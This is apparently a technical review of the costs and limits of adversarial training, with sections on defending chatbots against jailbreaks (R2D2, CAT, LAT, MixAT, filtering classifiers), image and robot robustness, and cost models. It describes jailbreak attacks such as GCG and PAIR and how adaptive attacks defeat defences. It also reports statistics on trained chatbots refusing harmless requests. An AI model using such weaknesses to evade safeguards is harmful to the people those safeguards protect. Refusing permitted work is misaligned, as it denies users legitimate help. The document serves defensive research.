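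The 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. They used 4,000 improved prompts. Without reuse, producing these at 20 minutes each would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, so reuse cut the computation roughly tenfold. Shorter attack strings might cut it further. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on added strings of one length can protect against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the trained length.

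GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

### CAT perturbs the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), by Xhonneux and colleagues, avoids the search over words. It adds a small perturbation δ to the embeddings of a harmful request and adjusts it with ten steps of PGD to make the harmful answer more likely. Embeddings are ordinary numbers, so the gradient works as well as it does for pixels. The model then learns to refuse the perturbed request, with nearly the same loss as in R2D2. (CAT uses $\log p_{\text{harmful}}$ as the first term, because R2D2's version gave a much worse balance between safety and usefulness.)

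The perturbed embeddings usually match no real words, so nobody could type the attacks that CAT trains on. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the training still helps against real prompts. GCG became less effective against all the models they trained, and fine-tuning one of them without the attacks did not make it more robust. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation of why the protection carries over to real prompts.

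R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to create one attack, while CAT needs 10 of each, about 128 times fewer passes in total. On one A100, a weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single attack step in CAPO, a variant of CAT, and the model was similarly robust but slightly less useful.

### LAT perturbs the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks deeper in the network by perturbing activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb them at four layers spread through the model, again using PGD to find the perturbation that makes a given harmful answer most likely. They reason that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there may trigger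 the harmful behaviour itself instead of one particular wording.

They trained Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta, using LAT together with embedding attacks. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the training took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The pass count overstates the reduction in computing time because a GPU can test many of GCG's candidates in parallel.

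Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, compared the training bills for Zephyr-7B, another chat model:

| Method | GPUs | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | $192 |
| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | $8 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 1 H200 | 16 h | $80 |

The R2D2 row uses the time that Mazeika and colleagues reported. By this measure, R2D2 takes about ten times as much time as CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues claim a 299-fold difference in compute, but they count passes and assume 2,000 R2D2 updates, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. LAT takes less time than CAT, probably mostly because it runs for 100 updates instead of 760.

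Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, first rewrites about half of the harmful requests in more persuasive language and then perturbs the embeddings as CAT does. Searching over words is still slow, as the last row shows. Using GCG for only a tenth of the training prompts, with a fifth of the usual search steps, made training take nearly eight times as long.

### A low-rank version of LAT

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) tried to further reduce the computation LAT needs, working with text classifiers built on language models rather than chatbots. By their formula, a LAT step on Llama-3.1-8B takes about as much computation as 22 forward passes, 15 for the eight-step attack and 7 for the weight update.

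Their method reduces both parts. For the update, it freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations *h* at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}\big(Wh+b-Rh\big)$$

*R* picks out 64 directions among the thousands in *h*, and *W* and *b* set new values along them, leaving everything else in *h* unchanged. The method computes the attack's perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the units in certain layers. It keeps the units with the largest product of activation and gradient. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 33% of the time after training with this copy, compared with 95% after training with a copy whose units were removed at random.

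The main results are for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Compute is in trillions of FLOPs per step, and the success rates are for GCG.

| Model | LAT compute | Low-rank compute | Saving | Attack success, LAT | Attack success, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 31% | 14% | 33% |

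The method saves an average of 29.6% of computation, the paper's headline figure, but it saves only 16% on the largest model, Llama, where the attack success rate rises from 2% to 15%. Without any defence the rate is 97%, so the method still provides most of the protection. The update's lower computation alone explains the whole 16%, which suggests that the Llama figure leaves out the saving from the smaller copy. Including it should bring the total to about 28%. A useful comparison would be ordinary LAT with its attack cut from eight steps to six, which would save about 17% without any new components.

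The low-rank method is sometimes more robust than LAT. On a spam-detection task with Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 8% of the time against the low-rank method and 29% against LAT. The method also reduces memory use more than computation. For Qwen-2.5-3B, peak memory fell from 56 GB to 15 GB, and each step took 13% less time.

These success rates come from 100 texts and a GCG search of ten rounds, whereas attacks on chatbots commonly run for 500. He and colleagues didn't test attacks designed around the defence, such as ones that exploit knowing which layer holds the correction. The 15% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

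### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, but it is useless. Adversarial training moves chatbots somewhat toward refusing everything, and the loss term for ordinary conversations only partly prevents this.

Dékány and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch models that refuse too much. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column shows how many of 40 harmful requests the model answered under at least one of their attacks.

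| Zephyr-7B trained with | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Harmful requests answered under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.8% | 56.2% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | 56.1% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 50.8% | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| LAT, penalty for changed outputs | 93.2% | 55.4% | 97.5% |
| LAT, ordinary conversations | 38.4% | 22.9% | 52.5% |
| MixAT | 74.0% | 55.8% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 56.4% | 55.9% | 7.5% |

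R2D2 made the model refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests but lowered its MMLU score by only 0.1 points. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that the refusals barely affected the score because developers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that format text as a conversation, and R2D2's refusals appear mainly when the template is present. In a conversation, the R2D2 model refused even "Tell me a story", because the harmful requests in its training data were also phrased as commands and it had partly learned to recognise that phrasing instead of harm. It answered when the user phrased a request more politely, even if the request was harmful.

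Mazeika and colleagues concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance based on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Their model scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. The test was too lenient to reveal the problem. Any project that trains a chatbot this way should measure refusals directly, with the chat template on.

The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3-8B model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble harmful ones. When Dékány and colleagues ran the released LAT version of Llama-3-8B on XSTest, it answered only 63.6%, compared with 98.0% for the original model. The LAT version also scored lower on MMLU, at 58.3% compared with 60.8%.

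MixAT has the best balance on Zephyr-7B, but the result doesn't extend neatly to other models. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT answered 40.0% of the harmless requests, and at least one attack worked on 25% of the harmful ones. The released LAT model had 63.6% and 40%, so a developer would have to choose between them. (LAT may also deserve better than its two rows in the table, since Dékány and colleagues had to train those models themselves and found LAT hard to tune.)

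A developer can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training with almost no extra computation. MixAT uses LoRA, which adds trained matrices to the model's original weights, and multiplying these matrices by a number below 1 weakens the effect of the training. Dékány and colleagues found that factors between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

### Stronger attacks on the trained models

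Small test sets make robustness figures for chatbots much less reliable than those for image classifiers. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. Dékány and colleagues tested the released Zephyr models and found nearly the reverse, 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both groups used only 40 requests. Chatbot research also lacks a standard attack that everyone runs, like AutoAttack for image classifiers.

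New attacks change the results more than noise does. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) retested the main methods on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests and five kinds of attack. Four of the attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time against CAT, LAT and a version of MixAT. The fifth uses a separate text generator to write varied, natural-sounding prompts and doesn't need gradients from the defended model. It succeeded 88% of the time against CAT, 94% against LAT and 77% against the MixAT version.

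Hu and colleagues' own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), runs CAT on prompts from that kind of generator. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 most effective for each. At least one attack then worked on 36% of the test requests. The model answered 46.4% of XSTest, the same as with CAT, and its MMLU score was unchanged. (The original model answered only 66.0% in their tests, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Dékány and colleagues.)

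This is a large improvement with no apparent loss of usefulness, but the comparison somewhat favours DAT, because DAT trained on the attack that broke the other methods. A different generator might do better against DAT. That would fit with *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which reports that attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences by adapting to each one.

### A separate filter

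Instead of changing the chatbot, a developer can train a second model to block harmful conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this with its constitutional classifiers. Developers write a list of rules about what is harmful, generate example conversations from it, and train the classifier on them. The chatbot keeps its general abilities, and its training doesn't need to include a search for attacks, but the classifier has to run whenever the chatbot does.

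*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the running cost by filtering in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the chatbot has already computed, so it costs almost nothing. It passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model. The system needs 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation. If that generation added about 24% to the running cost, the new one adds less than 1%. (The 40-fold reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to a costlier intermediate design.)

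In a month of real traffic, the new filter flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false-refusal rate is at most one in 2,000. Little of the drop from 0.38% comes from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system flagged only 0.073%.

This 0.05% is not comparable to the roughly 50% of XSTest that CAT refuses, because XSTest consists of requests chosen to provoke refusals, and ordinary traffic contains few of them. The filter also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower range than the harmful requests used to test CAT and LAT.

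The filter has had a more demanding test than most adversarially trained chatbots, because people attacked it and could change tactics as they went. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. No attack worked on all eight. Testing of the older system found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the testers would have found about four in the new system, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. Official testing of an intermediate two-stage version also found no attack that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

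## Edge cases that the training does not cover

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of change that the training attack makes. Larger changes of that kind get through more often, and a different kind, such as a small rotation of the image, can defeat an image classifier almost completely. New kinds of attack have also broken chatbots that resisted older ones. Training against several kinds of change at once helps with those kinds, but it can nearly triple the training time and loses some accuracy against each. Natural edge cases are a separate problem. In tests on a robot and a simulated car, adversarial training often made performance worse in ordinary conditions.

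### Larger budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained five small CIFAR-10 networks, each at a single budget, and tested every network at all five budgets with 20-step PGD. The last row shows the results for their method.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
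| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Adjustable network | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

The network trained at 2/255 scored 79.3% at that budget but only 28.7% at 8/255, 14 points below the network trained at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 lost much less at smaller budgets, where it was 3.5 points behind at 2/255 and level at 4/255. Hou and Liu conclude that robustness carries over poorly between budgets, but their results support this mainly for attacks stronger than those used in training. A developer unsure of the attacker's budget can train for the largest plausible one, and the loss will be mostly in clean accuracy.

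The adjustable network takes the expected attack budget as an extra input, which it uses to rescale and shift its intermediate results. This adds only 4.6% more weights. Training draws a new budget at random for each example. On CIFAR-10, the network beats the specialists at all four attack budgets, but its clean accuracy is about one point below that of the ordinary network. However, each column in the last row uses a different setting, and a defender won't know the attacker's budget in advance. The method also did badly in an important case, a WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

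### Rotations and concentrated changes

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with an attack budget of 4/255. Its accuracy was 71.0% against the kind of attack it had trained on, but fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each picture, between that attack and a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels.

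Judging from the reported averages, a network trained on the usual attack scored about 9% against rotations and shifts alone, hardly better than the 5.9% of an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts instead scored about 83% against them and 0% against the usual attack.

They also tested an attack that limits the sum of all the changes (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the largest one (ℓ∞). When the attacker could choose between these two, accuracy was 16.4%. The ℓ1 budget was 2,000 brightness levels per picture, enough to push seven colour values across the whole scale. The training attack could make a larger total change, about 12,300 levels, but it could move each of the 3,072 values by at most 4 levels, so the network had never trained on a picture with large changes to a few values.

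Protection carried over much better from the ℓ1 attack to the ℓ∞ attack than the other way around. A network trained on the ℓ1 attack scored 66.2% against that attack and 53.4% against the ℓ∞ attack, which was not used in its training.

### Why the two kinds of robustness can conflict

Part of this conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh reused the artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues. In that task, an attacker allowed to move every feature by 0.06 can reverse the 10,000 weak features but can't flip the reliable one.

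Now consider an attacker who may instead make changes that add up to 2. Spending all of it on the reliable feature moves it from +1 to −1, whereas reversing the weak features would take a total of 600. A classifier can resist the first attacker by relying on the reliable feature, or the second by relying on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do both:

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{error under }\ell_\infty+\text{error under }\ell_1\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

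A classifier that always gives the same answer does equally well. There is also a proof of a similar but slightly weaker result for rotations and shifts, which can move the reliable feature to a position the classifier doesn't use.

Real pictures are less extreme than this, because networks trained on both attacks do resist both to a useful degree.

### Training against several attacks at once

The simplest way to cover several attacks is to run all of them on every picture and train on whichever result has the highest loss. With this method, Tramèr and Boneh raised accuracy from 16.4% to 61.1% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and from 8.7% to 65.7% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and rotations. If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, one network could match the weaker of two networks each trained against a single attack, which would give 66.2% for the first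 pair of attacks and 71.0% for the second. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about five points in each case.

An attacker can also combine rotation and ℓ∞ changes instead of choosing one. When Tramèr and Boneh applied both to the same picture, using a fraction of the rotation budget and the remaining fraction of the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Attack computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) compares several ways to reduce this computation, using a small CIFAR-10 network and AutoAttack. The comparison covers ℓ∞ at 8/255, ℓ1, and ℓ2, which limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. A picture counts in the "all three" column only if every attack on it fails.

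| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.2% | 47.4% | – | – | – | 78 |
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1, at random | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% | 78 |
| Average over all three | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | – |
| Worst of all three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 219 |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 157 |

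Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, runs only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, because resisting both also gives most of the protection against ℓ2. It trains on the worse of the two results. For images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, it also penalises any difference between the network's outputs under the two attacks. To recover some clean accuracy, it mixes in the part of an ordinary training update that agrees with the adversarial one.

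RAMP's lead over the worst-of-three method is about the size of the variation between runs, so its real advantage is that it takes 28% less time. Choosing one attack at random for each batch seems to offer the best balance between accuracy and training time. It takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training and scores only 2.2 points below RAMP on all three attacks, although against ℓ∞ it scores nearly five points below a model trained only against ℓ∞.

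*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) builds one attack that picks the most damaging kind of step at each stage. It reports 47.0% accuracy against the same three kinds of change, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. This advantage disappears in the results that Jiang and Singh collected, where training on the combined attack gives 43.9% and the worst-of-three method gives 44.0%.

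### Attacks that were not in the training

A developer can't list every attack in advance. Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore tested networks on six attacks that they kept out of training (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). The attacks add fog, snowflakes or striped noise, warp the picture, alter its JPEG compression, or make an ℓ1 change. For each attack, a search finds the most harmful settings, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

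Their score compares a network's accuracy with that of the best network trained on the same attack, so 100 means equally good. These are the results for ℓ∞ training on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
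| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

This is good evidence that adversarial training gives some general protection. Even the smallest budget more than doubled the score on unseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Training against ℓ2 changes raised the score further, to 50.7, with gains against every unseen attack except fog. That is still far below the specialists, which scored above 80 against their own attacks.

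Raising the ℓ∞ training budget beyond 8/255 made the network worse against all other kinds of attack. A developer who tests only with ℓ∞ attacks would miss this, because the score on those attacks rises from 72.1 to 88.1. The advice to train for the largest plausible budget therefore holds only if the attacker is sure to use the same kind of change as in training.

Adding an ℓ∞ attack to ℓ2 training doubled the computation but raised the score only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple alterations and uses no attack, raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

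Jiang and Singh found a larger benefit from training on several attacks. They tested WideResNets on CIFAR-10 against six unseen attacks and against common corruptions, which are fixed alterations such as blur and noise, applied without searching for the worst case. One of the attacks can change any nine pixels, so it is the closest of the six to a patch or sticker placed on an object.

| Training | Common corruptions | Nine repainted pixels | All six unseen attacks |
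|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 73.4% | 55.5% | 19.1% |
| ℓ1 only | 78.2% | 79.0% | 12.8% |
| Worst of three | 71.0% | 56.2% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 55.5% | 26.1% |
| A method designed for corruptions | 91.1% | 74.1% | 0.0% |

Training on several attacks improved the last column by five to seven points but did not help against the nine-pixel attack. A network trained on ℓ1 changes, which are similarly concentrated, did more than 23 points better against that attack. The network in the last row handled natural corruptions best by a wide margin, but at least one of the six attacks succeeded on every picture.

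Defended models do worse when an attacker can choose from more kinds of attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness has improved over time, but every model does worse than random guessing against the most damaging attack. This test is very harsh because it includes the strongest version of every attack.

### Blur, noise and new pictures

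A developer can sometimes train directly on natural edge cases. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet, on 10,000 altered pictures. They trained each copy on either blur or random noise, at one of three strengths. The paper calls this adversarial fine-tuning, but the alterations were fixed filters, so the method avoids the computation that an attack requires.

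On 1,000 new pictures with strong blur, training on strong blur raised accuracy from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on the mildest blur raised it to 72.5%, so the benefit extended to stronger versions of the same corruption. But training on blur didn't help with noise, or vice versa, and neither changed accuracy on unaltered pictures much. With only 1,000 test pictures, the experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two, but not one close to the ten-point gain on blur.

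Gao and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning, the correct class emerged at an earlier layer, but the features the network used to represent pictures were nearly the same as before. This fits the lack of transfer, since the network seems to have adapted to one corruption without learning more robust features.

Training on severe shifts in the data doesn't always protect against milder ones. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees* (2023) reports that training on strongly shifted data sometimes protected against every milder shift of the same type, but sometimes helped little or reduced accuracy on milder shifts. Developers should therefore test models on shifts of several strengths.

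Robustness to an attack carries over much better to new pictures than to new attacks. Croce and colleagues attacked the networks on their leaderboard using pictures from other datasets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, including a newly collected test set and a corrupted one. The networks largely kept their robustness to the attack they had trained on, and the ones that did best on CIFAR-10 also tended to do best on the other datasets. This is some evidence that leaderboard scores don't depend entirely on one test set.

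Adversarial training does not necessarily help with unusual images that nobody has tampered with. When Xing and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, for example, its accuracy on the natural edge cases in ImageNet-A fell by more than half.

### A robot that follows a person

A robot acts on its network's outputs, so a few extra errors can matter more than they do in a photo classifier. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), using a wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network detects hand gestures in the camera images that switch the robot on or off. Another turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven motor commands.

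They trained the camera network on FGSM examples. For the laser network they used a more general method, which replaces the small region around each training picture with any region of inputs that needs a particular answer:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_j}L(\theta,\tilde x,z_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on *n* training examples. Each $D_j$ is a dangerous region, here a set of laser readings that show something less than 20 cm ahead, and $z_j$ is a safe answer, meaning any command except driving forwards. λ sets the weight of the safety rules. The training computed an upper limit on the maximum instead of searching for it with PGD, so the finished network was guaranteed to satisfy the rules.

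The group tested each network in seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway or direct sunlight. Strictness means the budget, measured in brightness levels, for the camera network and the scope of the safety rules for the laser network.

| Strictness | Camera: validation accuracy | Camera: harmful misreadings | Laser: validation accuracy | Laser: scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 98.4% | 2 | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
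| 1 | 92.8% | 2 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | – | – | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary laser network was the only one to complete every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forwards with a large object 10 cm in front of it. The stricter networks were immune to this attack but performed worse.

The camera network's errors were scattered across all the scenarios, whereas the laser network, with the two milder sets of rules, failed only while driving forwards in situations close to those that the rules covered. These errors matter because a robot in a narrow hallway is often near the limit of what is safe.

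These results come from one robot and seven scenarios. The camera network is also a poor test of the method because it couldn't fit its own training data. The group fine-tuned only its last few layers on 1,825 pictures, and at a budget of 1/255 the network classified just 52% of the attacked training pictures correctly.

### The re-examination and simulated driving

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) addressed this weakness in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. The team, which included three members of the original group, trained 456 models on three tasks. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger penalties on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the weights as well as the pictures during training. They conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness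 "by an order of magnitude".

That seems fair for the laser network. Larger versions gained only a few points, and none that satisfied the safety rules reached the 80% accuracy the robot needs.

The conclusion is too strong for the gesture task. The team trained all the layers this time and collected 459 new test pictures that resemble real use. Robust accuracy here means accuracy on the validation pictures under a multi-step version of FGSM at 8/255.

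| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | 8/255 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The large transformer became more accurate on the new pictures after adversarial training. Its test accuracy is about five points lower than that of the best ordinary network, but its robust accuracy is almost 90 points higher. A stronger attack would probably reduce that advantage, but the tradeoff still seems worthwhile for a robot that might face an attacker.

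The driving results were much worse. The networks learned from a human driver's recordings to steer a car by predicting the curve of the road from a camera image. The team then tested them in a simulator built from real recordings, with 100 runs in each of four conditions, and counted how often the car left the road. The training data included summer and winter driving but no autumn or night driving.

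Most of the networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. At the larger training budgets, no adversarially trained network drove safely even in those familiar conditions. Larger networks and transformers performed better after heavy adversarial training, but no adversarially trained network could handle autumn and night. Performance fell most in autumn, and ordinary training gave the best driving across all four conditions.

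Small changes to colour values have little in common with fallen leaves or darkness, so it is unsurprising that adversarial training didn't help. The harm it did is more worrying, because a developer might use it to prepare a car for unfamiliar conditions. The study didn't compare adversarial training with the more direct remedy of adding autumn and night recordings to the training data.

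## Deciding whether a project can afford it

For a model that handles many inputs, the accuracy lost to adversarial training is usually a bigger drawback than the extra computing. The loss affects ordinary inputs for as long as the model is in use, while the protection matters only when someone attacks. So the training is worthwhile if attacks are common, or if a successful one does far more damage than an ordinary mistake. Even then, a deadline can rule it out, because adversarial training slows each training run and a project usually needs many runs to find good settings.

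### What practitioners report

Most organisations do little to defend their models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools. Only six of the 28, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoned training data and only two chose adversarial examples. One analyst said their top threat was spearphishing and malware on their machines.

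The sample had no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. Organisations in those fields ought to be the most alert, so industry as a whole was probably even less prepared than the sample.

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out what keeps them from defending their models. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine-learning models, and only one had put a defence in place. Their training rarely covered the subject, they could not judge the risk, and in most of their companies nobody was responsible for it.

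One interviewee saw no time or energy left for defences because "the projects are squeezed into very short time intervals". Another, who worked on military intelligence, thought an adequate defence would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Most of the expense these people describe is skilled labour rather than computing. One interviewee expected customers to accept a loss of accuracy if an attack could wreck the project, but another said a bank would not, because its errors cost money.

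Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing platform, and their interviewees were mostly young men, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Several interviewees built sales or financial forecasts from a company's own data, where an outsider has little chance to alter an input. Going without a defence may be right for those projects, even if nobody consciously decided to.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey of 139 practitioners, supports this reading. Some respondents had experienced attacks on their models, but respondents worried more about ordinary security threats. Those who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because the way they used the model made it infeasible.

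More recent evidence is thin. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. About two-thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance, and they rated money as less important than ethics or convenience. Their main worry, like the bank's, was accuracy, though a sample this small can't establish much.

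### The break-even point

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the decision into a comparison of expected costs. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy *A*, and the robust one is less accurate by *z*. A share *p* of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its expected cost per input is

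$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p$$

The first term is for mistakes on normal inputs, and the second is for attacks. For the robust model, Raff and colleagues assume that an attacked input is no more likely to cause a mistake than a normal one:

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of error cost the same amount *c*, the two expressions simplify to $c(1-A+Ap)$ and $c(1-A+z)$. The robust model is then cheaper when

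$$z<A\,p$$

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy, down to 94.05%, and still be worthwhile. The average loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.6 points, which would be worthwhile only if at least 8% of inputs were attacks. A project that has no attackers and is concerned only with natural edge cases gains nothing to offset the lost accuracy.

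### When some attacks still succeed

The assumption about the robust model is far too generous, since even the best CIFAR-10 networks fail on about a quarter of attacked pictures. If the robust model gets a share *R* of attacked inputs right, its attack term becomes $c_a\,p\,(1-R)$. Setting the two expected costs equal gives

$$\frac{c_a}{c_n}=\frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,R}$$

The numerator is the extra share of inputs on which the robust model makes an ordinary mistake, and the denominator is the share on which it stops an attack. The ratio is how many times as harmful as an ordinary mistake a successful attack must be for the robust model to break even.

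The table gives this ratio for three cases. The first keeps Raff and colleagues' assumption. The second uses 53% robust accuracy, which is within the range that good CIFAR-10 networks reach without extra images. The third uses roughly the robust accuracy that the leading networks achieve with a large supply of generated images.

| Robust model | Accuracy loss *z* | Robust accuracy *R* | Attacks are 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% |
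|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 7.6 points | 87.4% | 0.8 | 9 | 87 |
| Typical network | 7.6 points | 53% | 1.3 | 14 | 143 |
| Leading network | 2.4 points | 71% | 0.3 | 3 | 34 |

For the typical network, adversarial training is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs at least about 14 times as much as an ordinary mistake when 1% of inputs are attacks, or about 140 times as much when 0.1% are. For the leading network, these thresholds are only about a quarter as high, so lower error costs later offset part of the extra spending on training.

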